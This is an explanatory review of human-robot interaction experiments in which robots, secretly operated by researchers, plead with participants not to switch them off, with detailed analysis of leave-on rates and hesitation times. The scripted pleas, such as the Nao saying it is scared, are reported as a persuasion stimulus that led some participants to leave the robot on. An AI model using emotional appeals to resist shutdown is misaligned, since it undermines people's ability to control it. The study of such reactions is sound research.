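# Will people switch off a robot that asks them not to? The experiments and what hesitation shows

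## How a switch-off experiment works

In a switch-off experiment, a participant works with a robot in a laboratory for a few minutes, and then a researcher tells them that they should, or may, switch it off. In most versions the robot responds with a spoken plea to stay on. The researchers record whether the participant switches the robot off and how long that takes. These experiments belong to the field of human–robot interaction, which takes many of its methods from social psychology. There are not many such studies. *It was Tragic* (2025), a paper about people's reactions when a robot shuts down, cites six works on the subject.

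In a switch-off experiment, a human and a robot tell the participant opposite things, and the participant, who can reach the switch, has to side with one of them. The set-up is artificial, but this kind of conflict may become common. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) expect people to face it more often as robots spread.

### What the participant meets

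In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had each participant play Mastermind, a code-breaking game with colours, on a laptop. The participant's partner in the game was the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. After eight minutes, a voice on a walkie-talkie told the participant to switch the robot off, and the robot immediately began to beg. The switch was a dial to the participant's left. Turning it slowed the robot's speech until it stopped.

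In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) used Nao, a small humanoid robot with an on/off button on its body. For about ten minutes, Nao and the participant planned a week of activities and then played a game with questions such as "pizza or pasta?" Őrsi and colleagues, at the University of Debrecen in Hungary, also used a Nao. Their participants talked with it in English, a foreign language for them, about a route across a board of landscape pictures.

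The shared task lets the participant get to know the robot before the switch-off, but only slightly. Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues (2024) say in the textbook *Human-Robot Interaction* that most laboratory work in the field covers only "the first 10 minutes", when the robot is still a novelty, and that people's attitudes and behaviour change with longer contact.

Beyond this common outline the three procedures differ a good deal:

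| | Bartneck and colleagues | Horstmann and colleagues | Őrsi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human's words | Written notice beforehand, then a spoken instruction | A spoken invitation: "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot" | An instruction before the task begins, with no reminder |
| What participants learn about switching off | It erases the robot's memory and personality forever | Holding the button down shuts the robot down | Anyone who voices doubt hears that it will not harm the robot |
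| Where the experimenter is | In another room | In another room | In the same room, behind a partition |
| The plea | "You are not going to switch me off are you?" | "I am scared that it will not brighten up again!" | "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." |
| Who hears the plea | Everyone | About half the participants | Everyone |

The human's words matter most for interpreting the leave-on rate, the share of participants whom the researchers count as not switching the robot off. A participant who is invited to switch the robot off but leaves it on has broken no rule and may simply have used the choice offered. After an instruction, leaving it on is a small act of disobedience. In none of the three experiments does a human keep pressing a reluctant participant to switch the robot off, whereas in Stanley Milgram's obedience studies an experimenter urged people to go on giving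 what they believed were electric shocks.

The stakes also differ. If switching off a robot destroys its memory and personality, the act is closer to killing than to putting a device away. Participants in Debrecen had switched the robot on themselves at the start, so they had some reason to think it would come back on. However, the two Nao robots' pleas gave listeners more reason for pity, because they spoke of fear, while the iCat's line expressed little more than disbelief.

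Where the experimenter is affects how closely participants feel watched. An experimenter behind a partition is close enough to ask for help, and a participant in Debrecen could leave the decision to the experimenter by saying that they did not know what to do. Participants can also feel watched when no experimenter is in the room. Horstmann and colleagues kept cameras running, which they told participants were there to check for the robot's mistakes, and they concede that people probably still felt observed.

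Researchers can only tell what effect a plea has by comparing it with silence. Horstmann and colleagues could do this because the robot said nothing after the invitation for part of their sample. When every participant hears the plea, researchers can still compare a clever robot with a dull one, or a robot colleague with a robot subordinate, but they cannot tell how those participants would have behaved if the robot had stayed silent.

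### Two outcomes

The leave-on rate is the share of participants who leave the robot on. Hesitation time, the other outcome, is the number of seconds between a cue and the participant's action. A participant can hesitate for a long time and still switch the robot off, or decide to leave it on almost immediately after hearing its plea. If every participant kept a hand on the dial for half a minute and then switched the robot off, the average hesitation time would be long but the leave-on rate would be zero.

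Őrsi and colleagues interpret a person's decision together with the time it took. They take a quick decision to leave the robot on to show more acceptance of its request than a slow one, and a quick switch-off to show a firmer refusal than a slow one. A long wait before switching the robot off therefore suggests that its plea had some influence on the person, while a long wait before leaving it on suggests that the instruction to switch it off did.

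The studies also time different intervals, so their results can't be compared directly. Bartneck and colleagues timed from the instruction until the participant had turned the dial all the way, which includes the robot's begging and the turning as well as any hesitation. Horstmann and colleagues timed from the end of the invitation, or of the plea if there was one, to the first push on the button. They excluded from the timing everyone who did not try to switch the robot off. In Debrecen, the experimenter used a stopwatch to time from the end of the plea until the participant began to press or spoke up, and recorded times even for people who left the robot on.

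### The hidden operator and the separate groups

A hidden experimenter controlled these robots and triggered their requests, while participants believed the robots were acting by themselves. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method. The experimenter usually follows a script. Horstmann and colleagues wrote the dialogue in advance, and the experimenter picked the fitting line as the conversation went along. To keep participants from guessing that someone was controlling the robot, the researchers told them that the study was testing a new algorithm, that the experimenter had to watch over a data transfer elsewhere, and that nobody could hear or see them during the task. In Debrecen, the experimenter controlled the robot from a laptop behind the partition and explained staying close by saying that the robot must not be left alone.

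The method ensures that the robot behaves nearly the same way for every participant in a group, which an autonomous robot could not guarantee. It also means that the experiments test how people respond to what looks like a robot's own request, not whether any robot could want to stay on.

Most of the comparisons use a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one version of the situation and the researchers compare groups. Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, generally prefer to show each participant every version where possible, since each person then serves as their own comparison and the study needs fewer people. But they make an exception for research on first reactions. A robot's plea is a clear case, because a participant who has heard it once will expect it the second time.

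Researchers often vary two things at once. Horstmann and colleagues made the robot either chatty or businesslike and had it either plead to stay on or say nothing, which gave four groups. Bartneck and colleagues also had four groups, because they varied both the iCat's intelligence and its agreeableness. This design can show whether one feature matters more when the other is present. However, each group has only a quarter of the participants, and some people press buttons faster than others whatever the robot does. Random assignment keeps those differences from systematically favouring one group, but in small groups they can still make the comparison less reliable.

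### Why anyone would hesitate

Most of these researchers start from the media equation. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people automatically apply the social rules they use with other people to computers, television and other media. Their standard example is politeness. You will probably be kinder about a book if its author asks how you liked it than if a stranger does. Similarly, Reeves and Nass found that people rated a computer's performance more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did.

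Reeves and Nass thought that people respond socially to computers even when they don't believe computers have feelings and know that the response makes no sense. They also thought people would deny doing it if asked. They attributed the response to evolution, because for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved like a person was one. If they are right, behaviour is a better way to detect the effect than interviews, which is part of the appeal of timing people at a switch.

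Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people and did not find the effect. (CASA, "computers are social actors", is the research programme behind the media equation.) The average rating was 5.7 whichever computer asked, compared with 5.6 and 4.5 in the original, which had ten people in each group. Heyselaar suggests that the effect occurs with technology that is still new to its users. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults under 30 no longer show it, while people of about 43 to 51 do. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tested whether the politeness finding of Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, extends to robots, and their data did not support the hypotheses. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*,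 however, argues that the theory applies to chatbots because they are still emerging and give richer social cues than a desktop computer could.

Most participants in the two Nao studies were students in their early twenties, an age group that seems to have stopped being polite to desktop computers. But a humanoid robot was new to nearly all of them, and if Heyselaar is right, people should still respond socially to technology that is new to them. By the same reasoning, the results may not carry over to people who live or work with robots every day.

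A second, narrower idea is animacy, which means how alive a thing seems to an observer, whether or not it is alive. Even simple movement can make a thing seem alive. Bartneck and colleagues point to research in which viewers saw plain geometric shapes on a screen as alive once the shapes seemed to dodge obstacles or chase a goal. A robot that talks, helps with a game and objects to being shut down gives many more signs of life. Horstmann and colleagues emphasize the objection because it makes the robot appear to have a will, and people learn to avoid acting against someone's will.

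Bartneck and colleagues drew two rival predictions from this. People who see a robot as a machine should have no trouble switching it off as long as its owner permits it, while people who see it as somewhat alive are likely to hesitate even with the owner's permission. Similarly, a neighbour's permission is enough for you to turn off their lamp but not to put down their healthy dog, because the dog's own interests count whatever its owner says. In the laboratory the experimenter stands in for the owner, and whether people hesitate shows how far they treat the experimenter's permission as enough.

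Inferring from a pause that a person believes the robot is alive is less reliable than predicting a pause from that belief, because a person may also pause out of curiosity or fear of breaking the equipment. What hesitation measures is still disputed.

### Reading the numbers

Reports of these experiments use the mean, which is the ordinary average, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals scatter around it. If five people wait 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 seconds before pressing a switch, the mean is 12 seconds and the standard deviation is about 1.6, so "12 seconds" describes everybody fairly well. If another five wait 4, 5, 5, 6 and 40 seconds, the mean is again 12, but the standard deviation is nearly 16, and nobody waited close to 12 seconds. Since a wait cannot be shorter than zero, a standard deviation about as large as the mean usually indicates that a few very slow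 people have pulled the average up.

Even if a plea had no effect on how long people wait, two groups would still differ somewhat because of who happened to land in each. The p value is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one the researchers observed. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below .05, the threshold that Horstmann and colleagues used. A p value of .03 does not mean there is a 97 per cent probability that the plea works, and it doesn't explain why people waited. A p value above .05 does not show that the plea had no effect, because a study with eight or ten people in a group can easily miss a real one.

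## The iCat experiment of 2007: everyone switched the robot off

In the iCat experiment, the earliest of the three, every participant whose data the researchers analysed switched the robot off. Bartneck and colleagues found that people took almost three times as long to switch off a clever, agreeable robot as a stupid, disagreeable one, and concluded that people see the first kind as more alive. This timing result is more disputed, and how far the conclusion holds depends on the details of the procedure.

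### The game and the partner

Participants began in a waiting area, where they read on an instruction sheet that the study's purpose was to develop the robot's personality by playing a game with it. They also read that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, with a warning that it would lose its memory and personality. Once they had asked any questions, the experimenter seated them between the robot and the dial and left the room.

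The iCat and the participant played Mastermind as a team. The robot proposed colours, and its ears lit up in the colour it named. Its advice came from a Mastermind-solving program that took the participant's last move into account, so the robot seemed to be thinking along with them. The researchers set the program to its highest level for the clever robot and its lowest for the stupid one.

The robot's agreeableness depended on how politely it spoke. In GBH's *No Mercy for Robots* (2013), a radio report on the experiment, Bartneck gives examples of the two styles. The agreeable robot would ask, "Oh, could I possibly make a suggestion now?" The other would say, "It's my turn now. Do this!"

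Participants noticed the bad advice. On a seven-point scale they rated the clever robot's choices in the game at 5.4 on average and the stupid robot's at 2.7. They also rated the robot's general intelligence, on scales such as foolish to sensible, and these ratings differed less, at 4.9 and 4.0. The researchers report no similar check of whether people found the agreeable robot more agreeable.

### The dial

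The switch imitates a scene in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which an astronaut disconnects the ship's computer, HAL 9000, by pulling out its memory modules. HAL's speech slows, its arguments become childish, and it ends by singing "Daisy Bell" more and more slowly. The paper's title is a line from that song.

Bartneck and colleagues built a dial that turned through 300 degrees, with labels for on and off. Turning it towards "off" slowed the robot's speech, and turning it back sped the speech up again, so participants could change their minds halfway. When the dial reached "off", the robot moved into a resting pose.

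Most people turned the dial in one quick movement. The researchers timed the turning separately, and the group averages ranged from 0.9 to 1.7 seconds. A typical participant therefore heard the voice run down for only a second or two, and nearly all of the delay came before the dial moved.

### Were participants forced?

Participants could have gone along with the robot's request and left it on. The experimenter was operating the robot from a second room, and Bartneck and colleagues state that they neither forced participants to switch it off nor encouraged them further. Eleanor Cummins wrongly writes in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* that an observing scientist forced all the participants to turn the machine off. IEEE Spectrum's *Good News* describes this part of the procedure correctly.

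The comparison with Milgram may have caused the confusion. In *Does The Design Of A Robot Influence Its Animacy and Perceived Intelligence?*, a report on a follow-up experiment in Kyoto, Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009) say that Milgram's work inspired the procedure. But they used only his dilemma and left out the experimenter who urged people to go on.

The participants were still under some pressure. The sheet had said they would "have to" switch the robot off, the voice on the walkie-talkie repeated the instruction, and nothing in the published procedure suggests anyone told them they could refuse. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to a mild instruction from someone who does not insist.

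### No refusals among 38 people

The researchers recruited 49 people, 33 men and 16 women, and paid them five euros each. Most had ties to Eindhoven University of Technology, and their average age was just under 25. The researchers dropped the first seven because a software error gave them the same Mastermind puzzle several times, which made the game too easy. They dropped four more because of irregularities in the procedure, including one person who had switched the robot off before being told to.

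That left 38 people, and all of them switched the robot off. The leave-on rate was zero.

A sample of 38 people is too small to rule out a low rate of refusal. If 5 per cent of people like these would leave the robot on, the chance that all 38 participants would switch it off is 0.95 to the power of 38, or about 14 per cent. If the true rate were 9.2 per cent, that chance would fall to 2.5 per cent, which is where the usual 95 per cent confidence interval ends. The data are therefore compatible with a true refusal rate of anything from zero to about 9 per cent. They do rule out a rate as high as a quarter or a third, for people like these and a set-up like this.

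The refusal rate is much less certain for any single version of the robot. Only eight people met the clever, agreeable iCat, which people were slowest to switch off. No refusals among eight people is compatible with a true rate of up to 37 per cent. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people are more likely to refuse to switch off a more appealing robot, and the four versions can be compared only by how long people took to switch them off.

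### The four hesitation times

The table gives the mean hesitation time in each group, with the standard deviation (SD).

| | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Clever robot | 15.3 seconds (SD 8.9), 8 people | 34.5 seconds (SD 23.1), 8 people |
| Stupid robot | 11.8 seconds (SD 6.1), 11 people | 17.7 seconds (SD 17.3), 11 people |

The "three times as long" in the paper's abstract compares 34.5 seconds with 11.8. Those two groups differ in both intelligence and agreeableness, so the ratio doesn't show the effect of either feature alone. Pooling the groups gives a better comparison for each feature. The 19 people with an agreeable robot took an average of (8 × 34.5 + 11 × 17.7) ÷ 19 = 24.8 seconds, and the 19 with a disagreeable robot took 13.3. The averages were 24.9 seconds for the clever robot and 14.8 for the stupid one. Each feature was associated with roughly ten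 or eleven extra seconds.

Bartneck and colleagues tested these differences with an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The ratio of the two, F, should be close to 1 if the groups differ only by chance. F was 6.52 for agreeableness (p = .015) and 4.21 for intelligence (p = .048), both with 1 and 34 degrees of freedom. Both results are significant at the usual .05 level, the second only barely. Participants' gender made no significant difference.

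In the table, people hesitated 19 seconds longer for a well-mannered robot than for an ill-mannered one when the robot was clever, and 6 seconds longer when it was stupid, but the researchers found no significant interaction between manners and intelligence. Their published figures imply an F of about 1.83 for the interaction, with a p value of about .18. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that people cared about a robot's manners mainly when it was also competent, although groups of eight and eleven could easily miss a real interaction.

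The standard deviations are a bigger worry. In the group with the stupid but agreeable robot, the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean, which suggests that a few people were very slow. If ten of the eleven had taken 12.5 seconds and the eleventh had taken 70, the group would have the mean and standard deviation in the table. Those ten would then have taken almost the same time as the group with the stupid, disagreeable robot. The long average for the clever, agreeable robot depends less on any one person. Without the slowest of those eight people, the mean would still be at least 26 seconds, whatever the individual times were.

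Analysis of variance also assumes that the spread within each group is about equal, and here the largest standard deviation is nearly four times the smallest. In *To kill a mockingbird robot*, a paper at the same conference about people destroying small robots with a hammer, the same team (Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues, 2007) converted their measurements to logarithms to reduce the influence of extreme values, then checked that the spread was even. They report neither step for the iCat times. A rough recalculation from the published means and standard deviations, using Welch's method, which allows each group its own spread, gives p values of about .03 for agreeableness and .07 for intelligence. The effect of agreeableness still holds, but the effect of intelligence becomes doubtful. With so few people, even the recalculation is approximate. Bartneck and colleagues say that readers should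 treat the results "with great care" because the groups were small.

### Listening, replying and the missing silent robot

Timing started at the instruction to switch the robot off, so the times include listening to the plea and answering it. Bartneck told GBH that participants "started to have dialogues with the robot", apologizing and explaining that it had to be done, but still did not do it right away. One woman said she would switch the robot off but didn't turn the dial immediately.

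These conversations, including the apologies, are good evidence that people responded socially to the iCat. They also make the hesitation times harder to interpret. Someone who lets a polite robot finish speaking before switching it off will take longer than someone who interrupts a rude one, and the difference may reflect courtesy rather than doubt about switching it off. The researchers don't report how long the robot begged, or whether it begged for equally long in all four groups. Other studies start timing at a different point, which helps show how much this matters.

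The experiment also can't show how the plea affected people, because it had no silent robot for comparison. Horstmann and colleagues noted this gap and were the first to fill it.

The warning about memory and personality has the same problem. Bartneck may well be right that people hesitate "in particular if this means that the robot would lose its memory or personality", as he told Popular Science, but everyone in his experiment had read the warning, so the data cannot show whether it slowed anybody down.

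### From hesitation to animacy

Bartneck and colleagues explain the times by reciprocity, citing the Latin proverb "one hand washes the other". Clifford Nass, co-author of *The Media Equation*, had found that people also reciprocate with computers. As GBH describes his experiment, participants spent about twenty minutes putting questions to a computer that was either very helpful or nearly useless. Then a message, shown either on that computer or on one across the aisle, asked them to do a dull colour-matching task to help the computer improve. People did much more matching for a computer that had helped them than for the one across the aisle, but if their own computer had been nearly useless, they did more for the one across the aisle.

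By analogy, a participant owes something to an iCat that gave good advice, and so hesitates to switch it off. Bartneck and colleagues argue that sparing the robot can repay this debt only if being switched off is bad for the robot, which it can be only if the robot is to some degree alive. They conclude that people who hesitate because of the debt must see the robot as somewhat alive.

But Nass's participants repaid a desktop computer with no face or voice, and Reeves and Nass held that people do such things while knowing that a computer has no feelings. If people reciprocate without believing that the machine is alive, then hesitation that comes from reciprocity is not evidence of that belief. Bartneck and colleagues could reply that the two favours differ, because colour matching improves a computer's performance, which makes sense for a machine, while sparing the robot makes sense only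 if it is alive. But a machine can be worth preserving even if it isn't alive. Participants had just read that the study was meant to develop the robot's personality. An instruction to erase that personality would puzzle some of them, and erasing it might seem a greater waste if the robot had played well.

Reciprocity also fits only half of the results. The agreeable robot gave no better advice than the disagreeable one, yet a robot's manners affected how long people took to switch it off at least as clearly as its intelligence did. Bartneck and colleagues say that agreeableness also seems to add to a robot's animacy. They support this with a passage from the roboticist Masahiro Mori about the Buddha-nature in machines, which they admit is a spiritual claim. A simpler extension of reciprocity would be that people return politeness with politeness. Enjoyment does not explain the pattern, because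 participants liked playing with the stupid robot more than with the clever one (5.3 against 4.4 out of seven, p = .020) but switched the stupid one off sooner.

The researchers considered one rival explanation at length, that a clever robot looks more expensive and people are more careful with expensive things, as they would be with a Fabergé egg compared with a chocolate one. They answered that this explanation assumes participants saw the robot as a mere object, since someone about to kill a horse thinks about taking a life before thinking about the price. They added that lifelikeness can make a robot seem expensive, but a high price does not make it seem alive. Their answer shows that the animacy explanation is coherent but gives no reason to prefer it, because whether participants saw the robot as a mere object is the point in question.

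It would have helped to ask participants how alive the robot seemed. The questionnaire had no such question, though it covered the game, the robot's intelligence and the feeling of partnership. Riddoch and Cross make this criticism in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* (2021), where they call the inference from hesitation speculative. Bartneck and Hu were similarly cautious about the hammer experiment in *Exploring the abuse of robots* (2008), describing the idea that participants saw those robots as "sort of alive" as speculation intended to stimulate discussion.

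In the 2007 paper, Bartneck and colleagues proposed that researchers measure animacy separately. If it turned out to be unrelated to how people treated the robot, they wrote, secondary factors such as cost would be worth examining. The Kyoto follow-up included this measurement. Sixty-two Japanese students played Mastermind with either the iCat or Robovie II, a humanoid robot 114 centimetres tall with movable arms. The warning, the plea and the dial were the same as in Eindhoven, but an alarm clock now gave the signal to stop. Afterwards participants rated the robot on six scales, including dead to alive and mechanical to organic.

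People who thought the robot more intelligent also tended to think it more alive, with a correlation of .56 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But hesitation time was not significantly correlated with either rating. The type of robot made no significant difference to how long people hesitated or how alive they thought it was. Bartneck and colleagues also write that they never had to force anyone to turn the switch, which suggests that nobody in Kyoto refused either, although they give no count.

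This is the most direct evidence on the animacy explanation, and it counts against it, though not decisively. Both robots in Kyoto always gave good advice, so the follow-up did not repeat either of the contrasts associated with longer times in Eindhoven. With 62 people, it could also have missed a correlation weaker than about .25, the threshold for significance. But a measure of animacy good enough to compare groups of eight people should show a stronger correlation than that.

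Researchers have kept using this interpretation even though a test failed to support it. In the Kyoto paper, Bartneck and colleagues cite the longer times for the clever robot in Eindhoven as a sign that behaviour matters more than appearance for animacy, although they had just failed to find a link between switch-off time and animacy. *It was Tragic*, from 2025, cites the 2007 experiment for the view that the time people take to turn off a robot indicates its animacy.

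## The Nao experiment of 2018: three in ten left the robot on

Unlike the iCat experiment, Horstmann and colleagues' experiment included a comparison group whose robot did not ask to stay on. Of the 43 people who heard their Nao plead to stay on, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. This is strong evidence that a robot's request can change what people do.

The hesitation times are harder to interpret. Press reports said the plea doubled them, but nearly all of the extra time came from one version of the robot, the one the researchers had expected to matter less.

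### Two versions of Nao

The researchers, from the University of Duisburg-Essen and RWTH Aachen University in Germany, tested 89 people and excluded four because of technical problems. That left 56 women and 29 men, with an average age of just under 23. Nearly all were students, most of them on technical courses. A few had encountered a Nao before, but none had switched one off.

The chatty version of the robot talked about itself, made jokes and referred back to earlier parts of the conversation. When someone preferred pizza to pasta, it replied, "One time I ate a pizza as big as me." It said its birthday was on Saturday and, before a break, that it was looking forward to carrying on. The task-only version answered the same choice with "You prefer pizza. This worked well. Let us continue." It revealed no feelings or preferences, but it was polite and also used speech and gestures. The experiment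 therefore compared two talking humanoids, neither of which behaved much like an ordinary appliance.

Horstmann and colleagues reasoned that a robot that had already shared its tastes and experiences would seem to have a mind of its own, making its plea more convincing. They predicted that people would leave this chatty robot on more often and take longer to switch it off, especially if it objected, but the results supported none of these predictions.

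### The invitation

Before the tasks began, the experimenter introduced the robot and pointed out its on/off button and several other functions. Nobody mentioned switching it off until the end, so these participants, unlike those in the other two experiments, had no chance to think about it in advance.

When the participants had finished the second task, they rang a bell. The experimenter told them over a loudspeaker that there was enough data, that saving it might take some time, and "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For about half of the participants, Nao immediately cried, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. The experimenter came back after a couple of minutes.

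Participants later rated whether the invitation had sounded like a request (1) or a free choice (5). The mean was 2.92, near the midpoint, but the standard deviation was 1.55. Evenly spread answers would have given a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the actual answers must have leaned towards the two ends, with many participants hearing a request and many others a free choice.

Only the people who heard a request faced a conflict between a human's wish and a robot's, and the paper does not report how many of the 13 heard one. Popular Science therefore overstates the result when it writes that 13 people "refused to comply".

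However, 41 of the 42 people who heard no plea did try to switch the robot off, whatever they called the invitation afterwards. Participants had just heard that the experimenter was saving data, but this result suggests that few left the robot on for fear of interfering. If that fear had been common, more of the people who heard no plea would have left the robot on too.

### Thirteen of 43

The researchers counted a person as switching the robot off if they tried to, whether or not they succeeded. This was sensible because the button was awkward, and counting only successful shutdowns could have made people who struggled with it look as if they had chosen to leave the robot on. Of the 71 people who tried to switch it off, 35 needed more than one attempt, and eleven needed the experimenter's help.

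Of the 43 people whose robot pleaded to stay on, 30 per cent left it on. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 45 per cent, so "three in ten" is only a rough estimate for people outside the sample.

The comparison with people who heard no plea is firmer. Only 2 per cent of them left the robot on, a difference of 28 percentage points, with an interval from about 13 to 43. If the plea had no effect, the 14 people who left the robot on should have divided about evenly between the two groups. Chance would produce a split as lopsided as 13 to 1 less than once in a thousand experiments. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the plea is the natural explanation, and it seems to have changed the decision of about 12 of the 43 people who heard it.

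The other 30, a majority, switched the robot off despite its plea. They were free to leave it on, and nobody was in the room to be disappointed if they did.

The robot's style made no significant difference to the decision (p = .240), and the researchers found no sign that the plea worked better for one version than for the other (p = .463). The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive are less likely to* reports that about a quarter of the 21 people who heard the chatty robot plead left it on, compared with more than a third of the 22 who heard the task-only robot. Since 13 people left the robot on in all, the counts must be five and eight. A gap of three people can't support the headline's claim that businesslike robots are more likely to survive. The difference is compatible with anything from a 14-point advantage for the chatty robot to a 37-point advantage for the task-only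 one. The experiment does count against a large benefit from friendliness, which the researchers had predicted.

Őrsi (2024), in *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions*, describes the Nao experiment as the only earlier study to report what proportion of people obeyed such a request. Strictly, the iCat experiment also reported one, since all 38 people switched that robot off. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference between the two results, because the iCat data allow a true refusal rate of at most about 9 per cent, while the Nao data suggest at least 19 per cent.

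The two experiments differ in too many ways to show what caused the gap. The most obvious explanation is the human's wording, since people in Eindhoven were instructed to switch the robot off and people in this experiment were invited to. But the Nao also has a more human shape and made a more pitiful plea. The stakes don't explain the gap, because they were higher in Eindhoven and should have made people there more reluctant.

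### Why 14 people left it on

Participants explained their decision in writing, and two coders sorted the answers of the 14 who had left the robot on. Some gave more than one reason:

| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| They felt sorry for the robot because of its fear | 8 |
| They did not want to act against its will | 6 |
| They had a free choice | 3 |
| They wondered whether the interaction would go on | 2 |
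| They were afraid of doing something wrong | 2 |
| The robot's behaviour surprised them | 1 |

Most of these answers concern the robot's feelings or wishes. One 21-year-old man wrote that a good human does not want to make anyone or anything afraid. Another said he'd had fun with the robot and would have felt guilty about doing something against its will.

The remaining answers do not involve sympathy. People may leave the robot on because they are unsure how to work the button or want to see what happens next, as they might with any unfamiliar machine. The paper doesn't report how far the categories overlap, but at least eight people gave a reason based on the robot's fear or will, and at most 13 did, because one of the 14 who left the robot on never heard a plea. So between 19 and 30 per cent of the people who heard the plea said they left the robot on for its own sake.

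Horstmann and colleagues present their results as support for the media equation, and the results do show that people gave weight to a robot's request, as they might to a person's. But Reeves and Nass described an automatic response that people would deny if asked, whereas these participants wrote openly that they had pitied the robot or respected its wishes. Their choice looks more like a considered decision, or at least one they were happy to defend afterwards, than the mindless habit in the original theory.

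### Where the doubling comes from

People who switched the robot off took an average of 10.0 seconds to make their first push after a plea, and 4.7 seconds after silence (p = .003). This is the doubling that the press reported. TechRadar's *Could you be emotionally blackmailed by a cute robot* wrote that 30 of the participants took twice as long as the control group, which sounds as though each of them did. The four groups look very different from one another:

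| Robot | Left it on | Mean hesitation time | Standard deviation | People timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty, plea | 5 | 6.19 seconds | 4.61 | 16 |
| Chatty, silent | 0 | 5.05 seconds | 2.18 | 21 |
| Task-only, plea | 8 | 14.36 seconds | 15.39 | 14 |
| Task-only, silent | 1 | 4.28 seconds | 2.49 | 18 |

The paper does not print the numbers in the last column, but these are the group sizes that reproduce its averages and test results.

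When the chatty robot pleaded, people who went on to switch it off took about one second longer than people whose chatty robot didn't plead. With the task-only robot, the plea added ten seconds and more than tripled the average, so it would be misleading to say of either robot that a plea doubles hesitation. Business Insider's *People in a new study struggled to turn off a robot when* said that people may have more sympathy for robots they perceive as "social" or "autonomous". The hesitation times don't support the claim about "social" robots, since people were slower to switch off the task-only robot.

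Unlike the iCat times, these exclude the time spent listening to the plea. But the standard deviation of 15.39 is larger than the mean and about seven times the smallest of the four groups' standard deviations. The 14 people in that group account for roughly 86 per cent of the variation within the groups, so the timing results depend heavily on them.

Four slow people could have produced the long average. If ten of the 14 had pushed the button after 5 seconds and the other four after about 38, the group would have the mean and standard deviation in the table. Most people would then have hesitated no longer than those whose robot said nothing, and the plea would have delayed only a minority for a long time. One very slow person could not have produced the average alone, because the mean without the slowest person would still be at least 10 seconds, whatever the individual times were. A median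 or a plot of the individual times would show whether a minority produced the long average, and the researchers published their complete data set with the paper.

As with the iCat, the spread differs too much between the groups for the standard analysis to be reliable. The researchers report a significant interaction between plea and style (p = .016) and a significant difference between the two pleading robots (p = .004). Recalculating with Welch's method raises these p values to about .06 and .07, while the overall effect of the plea remains significant at about .02. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the plea slowed people down, but the evidence that it did so more for the task-only robot is weaker. The researchers had predicted the opposite, which is another reason to want a replication before putting much weight on the difference.

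### The people missing from the times

The hesitation times exclude everyone who left the robot on, which is understandable because there was no button push to time. Statisticians call such times censored, meaning they are known only to be longer than the period of observation. The researchers also excluded two people who had tried to switch the robot off, one who misunderstood the announcement and one who had forgotten how to do it.

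Omitting the people who left the robot on from the average times mostly hides the effect of the chatty robot's plea. Judging by the times alone, that plea made almost no difference, yet about a quarter of the people who heard it left the robot on. A crude correction is to count each person who left the robot on as having waited two minutes, roughly as long as the experimenter stayed away. The averages after a plea would then be 33 seconds for the chatty robot and 53 for the task-only one, compared with 5 and 10 seconds after silence. These are not real hesitation times, because some people may have decided at once to leave the robot on, but they show that the chatty robot's plea had a considerable effect.

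The omission is a less likely explanation for the gap between the two pleading robots. It could have created that gap only by removing more slow people from the chatty group, but it removed five people from that group and eight from the task-only group. Őrsi and colleagues later found in Debrecen that people who left the robot on were slow to decide. If the same was true here, including them would probably have widened the gap.

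### A clash of impressions

Horstmann and colleagues explain the long times by a conflict between two impressions. After ten minutes with the task-only robot, people had come to see it as a machine. Its plea was the first sign of any emotion or will, and they needed time to make sense of it. People who had met the chatty robot were used to personal remarks and had probably already found some way of explaining them, so one more did not delay them. When the robot made no plea, neither group had anything unexpected to explain.

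This explanation fits the pattern well, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results and report no direct test. The ratings they collected could provide one. Participants used sliders from 1 to 101 to rate how easy, certain and clear the decision had been, and whether they'd had scruples about switching the robot off. If the explanation is right, people who heard the task-only robot plead should have found the decision less clear than anyone else did. The paper gives only averages for the whole sample, which were 75 for ease, 77 for clarity and 39 for scruples. Most people evidently found the decision fairly easy, but half the sample had heard no plea.

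Curiosity would produce the same pattern. An outburst from a dull robot is more intriguing than one from a robot that has been joking for ten minutes, and a curious person would wait to hear what came next. The delay was concentrated among participants who were keen on technology, and the researchers suggest curiosity as an explanation for them. Two of the people who left the robot on also said they wanted to see whether it would continue. A long wait may therefore reflect curiosity rather than confusion that made the decision difficult.

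Credibility is a third possible explanation, which the paper does not discuss. The chatty robot had said it once ate a pizza as big as itself and would soon have a birthday with cake and presents. Listeners knew this was untrue, so when it said it was scared, they had good reason to treat that as more of the act. The task-only robot had stated only plain facts about the task, so people may have taken its one alarming statement more seriously. They may also have wondered whether it was malfunctioning.

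The experiment also can't show how much of the delay came from the plea itself and how much from surprise at hearing the robot speak, because the robot in the comparison group stayed silent. People might have paused for just as long if the task-only robot had unexpectedly recited a poem. A third group that heard a surprising remark without a plea would help separate the two effects. The problem is less serious for the leave-on rate, because most of the people who left the robot on referred to what it had said.

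### Liking, stress and signs of life

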